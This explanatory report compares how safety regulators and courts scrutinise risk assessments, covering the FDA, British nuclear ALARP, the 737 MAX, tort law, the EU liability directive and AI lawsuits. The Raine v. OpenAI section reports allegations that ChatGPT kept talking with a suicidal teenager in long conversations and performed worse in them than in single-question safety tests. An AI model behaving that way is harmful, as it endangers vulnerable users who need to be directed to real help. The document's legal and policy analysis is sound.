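Ofcom can judge an assessment only if it obtains a copy. It asked 4chan, an American message board, for its illegal content risk assessment, and 4chan did not provide it. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the company £20,000 for failing to respond to its requests for information, plus £100 for each further day of delay, up to 60 days. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. Because the fine was for not responding, Ofcom did not have to decide whether any assessment 4chan might have written was suitable or sufficient.

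## How do safety regulators judge a submission before they approve a product or plant?

A regulator that grants permission in advance rarely has the difficulty Ofcom had with 4chan, because an applicant that submits nothing cannot start. These regulators employ doctors, statisticians and engineers who can question the science in a submission, whereas a court would usually defer to it. What the applicant must show and how much evidence the regulator checks itself differ between medicines, nuclear plants and aircraft.

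### What a drug company must prove

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new drug unless the company provides "substantial evidence" that it works. Federal law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials, although the law lets it rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. The company must also adequately test the drug's safety. Almost every drug harms someone, so the FDA weighs the side effects against the benefit, and tolerates far worse ones in a cancer drug than in a headache pill.

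The maker of a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker need only show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA then concentrates on the differences between the two, so a weakness in the older device may carry over to the new one.

A drug company submits the results for each patient as well as the averages, so FDA statisticians can rerun its analysis and try others. Suppose 100 patients dropped out of a trial, most of them from the group taking the drug. The company might assume they would have done as well as the patients who stayed. A reviewer can assume they would have done worse and see whether the benefit disappears. Inspectors can also visit the hospitals and compare patients' records with the data the company sent.

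Even a perfect reanalysis cannot reveal side effects that the trials were too small to detect. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of harm after it approves a drug.

### A refusal letter

If the FDA will not approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter". The letter describes the specific deficiencies and may recommend what the company should do about them, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, says most refusals concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites a study of 151 applications that failed their first review, 32% of which had deficiencies in effectiveness.

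The FDA sent one such letter to PTC Therapeutics in 2025 about vatiquinone, the company's drug for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease that gradually damages the nerves and makes it hard to walk. PTC's trial had missed its primary endpoint, the measure of success the company had chosen in advance. PTC pointed to a better result on the part of the trial's rating scale that measures how steadily patients stand and walk. The FDA held the company to the primary endpoint and called for a new trial, Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* reports.

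The FDA is strict for a statistical reason. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and a company tries 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks positive is about 64%. A company that could choose its measure afterwards would therefore often find something to report. PTC's measure was more plausible than a random pick, since walking matters greatly to these patients, but the FDA could not tell from the same trial whether the drug had helped or the company had been lucky. In a rare disease, a second trial to find out may take years, and patients have few other treatments.

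The FDA made different complaints in its letters on other products. It wanted more confirmatory evidence for Lytenava, an eye drug, and found quality problems with Zircaix, a radioactive product for medical scans.

Until recently the FDA usually released these letters only after it had approved the drug, so outsiders seldom saw why a product had failed. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, and it later added 89 on pending or withdrawn applications. It stopped publishing them in April 2026, after an anonymous drug company filed a petition, and has since resumed, according to the consultancy RSM. Drug companies had complained that hasty publication could expose confidential information. The letters help other applicants learn what the FDA expects and let outsiders compare how it treats similar drugs.

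### Why Britain required safety cases offshore

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Staff had not properly followed the permit system that should have told the night shift about the missing valve. A government inspector who visited the month before had not noticed that staff were using the system improperly.

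Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the old system of regulation was part of the problem. Detailed rules specified what equipment operators had to fit, and inspectors checked that they had fitted it. An operator could follow every rule without studying how a fire might spread on its own platform. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, as nuclear plants and large chemical works on land already did in some form. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. He also wanted HSE to take over regulation from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in producing oil.

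A safety case can fail in its evidence or in its argument. Suppose an operator claims that its reactor will stay cool if the main pump fails, because a backup pump will start within 30 seconds and the fuel would take ten minutes to overheat. Its evidence is a set of pump tests and a temperature calculation. The tests may be genuine but show only how a new pump behaves, while the operator plans to run the pump for 40 years. Even if the evidence is sound, the argument may be wrong because the same flood would stop both pumps.

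To write a case, engineers identify hazards, set safety requirements to deal with them, and then check whether those requirements have created new hazards. They repeat this until no new hazards appear (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). If they add a fire suppression system to a bay of electronics, for example, they must also ask what happens when that system fails.

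### How nuclear inspectors question a case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a set of safety assessment principles, including nine numerical targets. Each target has two levels. A new plant should at least meet the first. Once it meets the second, inspectors stop pressing for further reductions in risk, although the operator must still make them if it reasonably can. In a design review, inspectors begin with written queries. They raise a formal "observation" if they see a possible shortfall, as they did over internal hazards in Rolls-Royce's small reactor, and an "issue" if the problem could prevent them from accepting the design.

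ONR's radiation target for people living near a plant is based on a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation assumes that each sievert, the unit of radiation dose, raises the risk of a fatal cancer by 5 percentage points. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The economist John Fingleton (2025) points out in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, his report for the prime minister, that a transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much.

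ONR describes this figure as a guide to when inspectors should stop asking questions, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treat it as a target. He thinks inspectors' examples of good practice have become requirements in the same way.

Fingleton's best example is Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which had its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for that type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a very different reactor. They suggested alternatives, one of which needed a 230-metre ramp. According to Fingleton, some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent considerable time and money answering them. Fingleton kept the evidence behind his case studies confidential, so outsiders cannot hear the inspectors' side. But if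 he is right, expert reviewers can push an applicant towards a worse design, which judges seldom do.

### How low is "reasonably practicable"?

British operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner's widow sued after a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed him. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, 2017). The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much (Barbados Labour Department, *Reasonably Practicable*).

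HSE's test, which weighs risk against money, time and trouble, comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment. He held that the owner escapes liability only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the money, time and trouble. The Board had not shown this, so the widow won.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* distinguishes ALARP from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefit, unless the cost is grossly higher.

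Suppose a £1 million measure would cut each worker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, for 50 workers over 20 years. The yearly reduction of 0.00009 per worker, multiplied by 50 workers and 20 years, gives 0.09 expected deaths prevented. The measure would cost about £11.1 million per death prevented.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* values a prevented workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the loss of life and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. The benefit of the measure is 0.09 times the total, or about £204,000, so the cost is 4.9 times the benefit.

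HSE has no formula for deciding whether 4.9 is "gross", and it notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. Its nuclear specialists started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the employer could refuse to pay for the measure. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from Britain's pipeline operators, recommends a factor of 10, which would make the measure compulsory. The disproportion is probably gross, because the factor of 3 fits these workers better. Pipelines mainly endanger the public, and HSE expects a higher factor only where the risk is higher, whereas these workers' starting risk is only a tenth of the most that HSE would normally tolerate for a worker.

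Small changes to the assumptions can reverse that answer.

| Assumption | Net cost | Value of deaths prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £1,000,000 | £204,000 | 4.9 |
| Future benefits discounted by 1.5% a year | £1,000,000 | £175,000 | 5.7 |
| Starting risk of 1 in 5,000 | £1,000,000 | £430,000 | 2.3 |
| Measure also prevents £400,000 of damage | £600,000 | £204,000 | 2.9 |

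An employer that underestimates the starting risk by half can therefore avoid a measure it should have adopted. An inspector who reads only the final ratio would miss this, so HSE wants employers to show how the result changes with each assumption. HSE also does not let employers rely on the calculation alone or use it to avoid established good practice. If similar factories already use the £1 million measure, and HSE recognises it as good practice, the employer must adopt it or find something at least as effective.

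### Should the test change?

Fingleton wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. He argues that the case law is inconsistent, because Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The magazine SHP has also noted that *Edwards* was a compensation claim and predates the 1974 Act under which HSE now prosecutes employers. In the worked example, a starting risk of 1 in 5,000 gave a ratio of 2.3, so the employer would probably have to pay under the present test but might not under Fingleton's.

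The UK government was more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define gross disproportion in law, consult on the wording and maintain the present level of protection. They also called safety cases excessively detailed, and want operators to write short ones that their staff understand and use. In 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), lawyers warn that changing the test could affect every dangerous industry that the 1974 Act covers.

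By September 2026, only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, according to a think tank's count reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes new guidance on safety cases that ONR has published. ONR expected to finish revising its assessment principles in December.

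Fingleton found that nuclear companies rarely calculate the costs and mostly argue about ALARP in words. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Policy Exchange, another think tank, that the ALARP ratios are to blame for much of the cost of Britain's new reactors, including £46 billion for Hinkley Point C (Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*). Fingleton instead describes companies adding safety features because they expect a dispute with the regulator to cost more. Hitachi-GE, for example, added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less stringent earthquake protection on a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

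### What the 737 MAX's reviewers did not know

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it by amending the existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

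Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, placed further forward, which could make the nose rise too easily in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor on the outside of the aircraft showed that it was too high. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of an aircraft that had been flying normally.

Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They rated this as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", because they assumed that the pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, civil aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Since Boeing had not classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic, it could let the software depend on one sensor.

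The assumption about how pilots would respond was weak. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the nose moved down, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause this. The fault also set off several alarms, so the pilots in the crashes had to work out which problem to deal with first. Boeing had made this harder by leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

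Boeing also had evidence against its own assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and called the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the FAA.

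In 2016 Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. They had reviewed a weaker version of the software than the one that went into service.

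Delegation made these gaps harder to find. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf, which the House Transportation Committee saw as a conflict of interest (Plane & Pilot, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). One argument for delegation is that the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to check every part. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers, and Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report, but the accident investigators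 and the inspector general had already found similar faults in the safety assessment.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so more testing of the code would not have prevented the crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all accidents caused by failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in deciding what the system must be able to withstand. They know of none in which engineers built the software incorrectly. Someone at the FAA needed to insist on knowing what would happen if the sensor failed and the pilots did not understand why.

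### Does expert approval work better than a court?

Expert regulators can check technical claims that a court cannot. FDA statisticians can rerun a trial's analysis, and nuclear inspectors can ask for another calculation before construction begins. The Supreme Court accepted the assumption that a nuclear waste repository would never leak partly because judges could not check it. A court would probably not have caught the MCAS problem in the Boeing 737 MAX either, because a challenger would have needed to know about the sensor and the judges would have deferred to the FAA on a technical question.

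Using these powers is expensive, and regulators have an incentive to use them too much. The public blames a regulator for the visible victims of a dangerous product it approved, but few people notice the patients who would have benefited from a drug it wrongly refused. Fingleton makes a similar point about nuclear power. He estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by replacing gas, but inspectors cannot count this when they decide whether to demand another safety feature.

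It is less clear how much of the delay comes from regulators. Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and ministers want to cut design reviews to two years, according to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026). But Fingleton accepts that regulation is only one cause, and says the industry has an excellent safety record. That record does not show how much protection a cheaper system would have given. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the case for deregulation rests on assumption and understates the safety risks. They also complain that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, which weakens any estimate of what delay costs. Expert approval does not prevent court challenges, and opponents have brought seven against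 Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C.

The greater weakness is that the applicant produces most of the evidence. The FDA reduces this problem by making companies name their measure of success before they see the results and then submit each patient's data. The FAA had no equivalent protection against an assumption that Boeing's own test pilot had contradicted. The ten-second test became public because a congressional committee had the power to demand Boeing's internal records, and by then both aircraft had crashed. A regulator can find such a test in time only if it requires applicants to submit unfavourable results and has enough staff of its own to read them.

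## What do courts ask about a manufacturer's risk assessment after someone is harmed?

A court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless or its product was defective uses the risk assessment as evidence of what the company knew and what it could have done. For example, the Boeing simulator session in which a pilot took ten seconds to respond would matter to a jury because it showed that someone at the company had seen the danger.

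### When is a precaution worth its cost?

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew was adjusting the mooring lines when the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water.

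In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Hand put no figures into this formula, but held the owner partly responsible because the harbour was crowded in wartime and it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during daylight working hours.

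Suppose a $2 million safeguard would eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company would be careless to go without the safeguard. If the safeguard removed only 30% of the risk, it would be worth $1.5 million, and the company could leave it out without being careless. The British ALARP test would probably still require it, because $2 million is not grossly more than $1.5 million.

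The answer also depends on who estimates the probability. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 2,500. A company that put the chance at 1 in 5,000 would decide against it, and a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have made that estimate. That is hard to judge for a new technology with no accident record. Juries seldom do the arithmetic and decide more loosely what a reasonable company would have done.

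The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if the damages would exceed everything it owns. If the company in the example has only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost from an accident is $1 million. It would save money by skipping the $2 million safeguard, even though a court would call that careless.

A company cannot escape liability just by doing what its competitors do. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force because courts look for reasonable practice. That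 goes somewhat further than the tugboat case, which held only that a court can demand more than the industry's custom. A later court could treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable practice without adopting it as the legal test.

### Design defects and the duty to test

A claimant can also argue that the product's design was defective. Many American courts then require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk and whose absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. If a heater tips over and sets fire to a carpet, the claimant might point to a cheap switch that would have turned the heater off.

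California is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show that a product is defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which will be hard if it never studied those risks.

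Manufacturers also have a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker sued the makers of asbestos products, and a federal appeals court held the companies to the knowledge of an expert in their field. It also required them to do as much research as the danger called for. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed.

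Many courts do not treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. In those courts, the claimant must show that a proper test would have exposed a defect or the need for a warning, and that fixing the defect or giving the warning would have prevented the injury.

### Does a regulator's approval protect the manufacturer?

Regulatory approval usually helps the manufacturer but does not settle the case. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) involved Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, which clinic staff injected into Diana Levine while treating her for a migraine. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of gangrene but did not tell staff to use an IV drip, a slower and safer method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate.

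Wyeth argued that federal approval overrode the jury's verdict. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen its warning before the agency approved the change, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one. The majority also noted that the FDA has limited resources and that manufacturers know more about their own drugs, particularly once they are on sale.

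A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had barred most such claims against makers of high-risk medical devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. The outcomes differed mainly because Congress had expressly overridden conflicting state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs.

### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank leaked and the car caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

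Many people know the Pinto case for a memo in which Ford supposedly decided that it was cheaper to let drivers burn than to fix the car. Ford had estimated that preventing fuel leaks would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million. It valued the harm prevented at about $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each.

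The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for the federal road safety agency in 1973, when the Pinto was already on sale. The memo concerned leaks when vehicles rolled over, not rear-end collisions, and covered cars and light trucks across the American industry. The $200,000 figure came from the agency. The jury in Grimshaw's case never saw the memo.

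Ford still lost on evidence about the Pinto. A prototype had leaked fuel in Ford's own crash tests after an impact at 21 miles per hour. The California Court of Appeal, which upheld the award in 1981, noted that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury had also seen a 1971 Ford report that recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting two years to fit protection around fuel tanks.

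### Does the law punish companies for writing down the risks?

Ford's memo essentially applied the Hand formula, and the cost of the precaution exceeded the expected loss. The law appears to encourage this reasoning, but a jury may see the same memo as proof that the company put a dollar value on people's lives and decided not to spend that much to protect them.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how almost 500 mock jurors judged companies that had compared costs with lives. Making the comparison did not make the jurors more lenient, and they tended to award larger punitive damages against a company that had placed a higher value on each life. They may have used the higher figure as a starting point for their awards. A lawyer who read these results might advise a client not to write such an analysis.

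One reply is that companies can already get candid advice under attorney-client privilege, which usually keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of court if their purpose was legal advice. But a company cannot make an engineer's test results secret just by sending them to a lawyer, and if it restricts the analysis to lawyers, the engineers who need it may never read it. Federal courts also generally bar claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective. California does not apply its version of this rule to strict liability claims.

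Legislators can also create safe harbours, which protect companies that meet certain conditions. Since 2005, for example, American hospitals have been able to report medical errors to approved safety organisations, and most courts cannot use those reports against them. Kierans and colleagues propose federal certification for AI developers, with a liability cap as an incentive, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear power. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the possible damage. Victims or taxpayers would have to pay for any damage above the cap, so the certification would need to be demanding enough to justify the cap.

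The law can also penalize a company for not looking for dangers, through the duty to test and through rules that let a court assume that evidence a company withholds would have hurt its case. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers a company's exposure to lawsuits, citing research with judges, attorneys and insurers on nuclear governance. This may be compatible with Viscusi's results, because records should help a company in court if it found a danger and fixed it, but will probably hurt if it found the danger, calculated the cost of the repair and did nothing.

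### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health.

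A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

European claimants have usually had less access to a company's internal documents than American claimants. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its risk assessment and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

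If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court will presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

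These rules give a company less reason to avoid writing an assessment, because a company with no test results will struggle to rebut a presumption. A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company's own failure to look for the defect does not excuse it.

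The directive will leave some AI cases uncertain. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is information, while a claimant would blame the software that produced it. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Several American lawsuits challenge how AI developers tested their products before release. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim that GPT-4o, the model he used, had a defective design, and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger.

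In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present a new model. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. These claims rest largely on press reports and remarks by employees. Even if the claims are true, the Raines must still connect the short review to a defect that harmed their son.

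The Raines also allege, inferring from a later OpenAI document, that the company had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions and that the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from longer conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5%. People often talk to ChatGPT at length, so single-question tests would have missed the conditions in which the model was weakest. OpenAI wrote that month that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

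The lower score suggests that a more realistic test was possible, which is relevant to the duty to test. It does not show what OpenAI knew in May 2024 or how often the model failed in ordinary use.

The Raines cite OpenAI's own earlier rules as an alternative design. They allege that from 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that five days before the launch OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. OpenAI also instructed the model to offer crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal might leave a person in distress without help. The family also cites clinicians who recommended a middle course, in which the chatbot would immediately explain that it is not human and direct the user to someone who can help.

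OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), it argued in its court filing that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to PolitiFact, it also argued that he broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. This argument may be the weakest, because under product liability law manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

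No trial has yet tested either account. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). When KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

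### Other lawsuits over AI testing

Other plaintiffs have repeated the claim about the one-week review, including in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe. They accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states' main argument depends on whether OpenAI's public statements matched what it knew, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

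Private claimants first have to persuade courts that a chatbot is a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a design-defect claim proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI companion chatbots. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. This early ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

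Claimants may also struggle to describe a better model. An engineer can add a switch to a heater without changing the rest, but a developer that retrains a model to be more cautious about self-harm may make it less useful to a nurse or a worried parent. Claimants can avoid some of this problem by proposing a change outside the model, such as parental controls or a filter that ends dangerous conversations.

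Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that even a developer that eventually wins may have to hand over its internal testing and risk assessments long before trial. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could then compare what its staff wrote before the launch of GPT-4o with what the company told the public.

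## How do reviewers detect box-ticking?

Box-ticking means producing an assessment that has the required form but could not have changed the decision. A plaintiff who obtains a company's internal emails can sometimes use them to prove it. Most reviewers have only the assessment and a few related documents, so they look for signs that nobody used it, such as a contract signed before the assessment began or a listed hazard that nobody addressed.

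### Checking the dates

The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, have a 1,500-year tradition of hunting whales, which an 1855 treaty with the United States protects. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whalers had almost wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the species had recovered, the tribe asked the federal government to help it get permission from the International Whaling Commission to take up to five whales a year. Congressman Jack Metcalf and several animal protection groups sued, arguing that the government had assessed the environmental effects only after it had agreed to help.

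| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signs a contract promising to seek a quota for the tribe |
| June 1997 | A lawyer for two of the groups complains that nobody has assessed the effects |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA issues a draft assessment, 28 days after agreeing to write one |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a new, similar contract |
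| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final assessment and finds no significant effect |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission meets, and approves a quota that the tribe can use |

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that NOAA had prepared its assessment too late, because its first contract already bound it to support the tribe. If the assessment had found a significant effect, NOAA might have had to break that promise. It could have avoided this by making the promise conditional on the result. Officials wrote in the assessment that they still had to decide whether to support the tribe, although they had settled that in writing 19 months earlier.

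The majority allowed an agency to start an assessment with a preferred option, as agencies usually do, but said it must still be free to change its mind. The judges ordered a new assessment and ruled that the government would have to prove it had followed the law if anyone challenged the new assessment.

Judge Kleinfeld dissented. He thought NOAA had not yet committed itself irreversibly, because the tribe could not hunt until further rules were in place. He also objected that his colleagues had set aside about 200 pages of expert work and public comment without identifying an error. He warned that if courts treated a recorded preference as a fault, officials would stop recording their preferences and choose authors they trusted to reach the preferred answer.

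Dates are good evidence of whether an assessment could have affected the decision, which is what matters for box-ticking, although Kleinfeld was right that they cannot show whether it is accurate. His warning about concealment is harder to answer, because an informal understanding between colleagues is much harder to find than a signed contract. The government's second attempt also failed. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit read the replacement assessment, found that it left substantial questions open, and required a full environmental impact statement.

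Reviewers of commercial products can compare the date of the assessment with the launch date. Snap, for example, dated its first DPIA three days before it released its chatbot. Staff may have begun the assessment earlier, but three days would have left little time to change the product.

### Comparing the stated reason with the real one

American courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gives. A dispute over the 2020 census tested what courts should do when they don't believe those reasons. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask every household whether its members were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the information to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted that many immigrants would refuse to take part and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves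 Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) explains that the Supreme Court found Commerce Secretary Ross's stated reason for his decision reasonable and reasonably explained. Under the usual test, he would have won. He lost because a different majority, with only Chief Justice Roberts in both, found that his stated reason did not match the evidence of how he had reached the decision.

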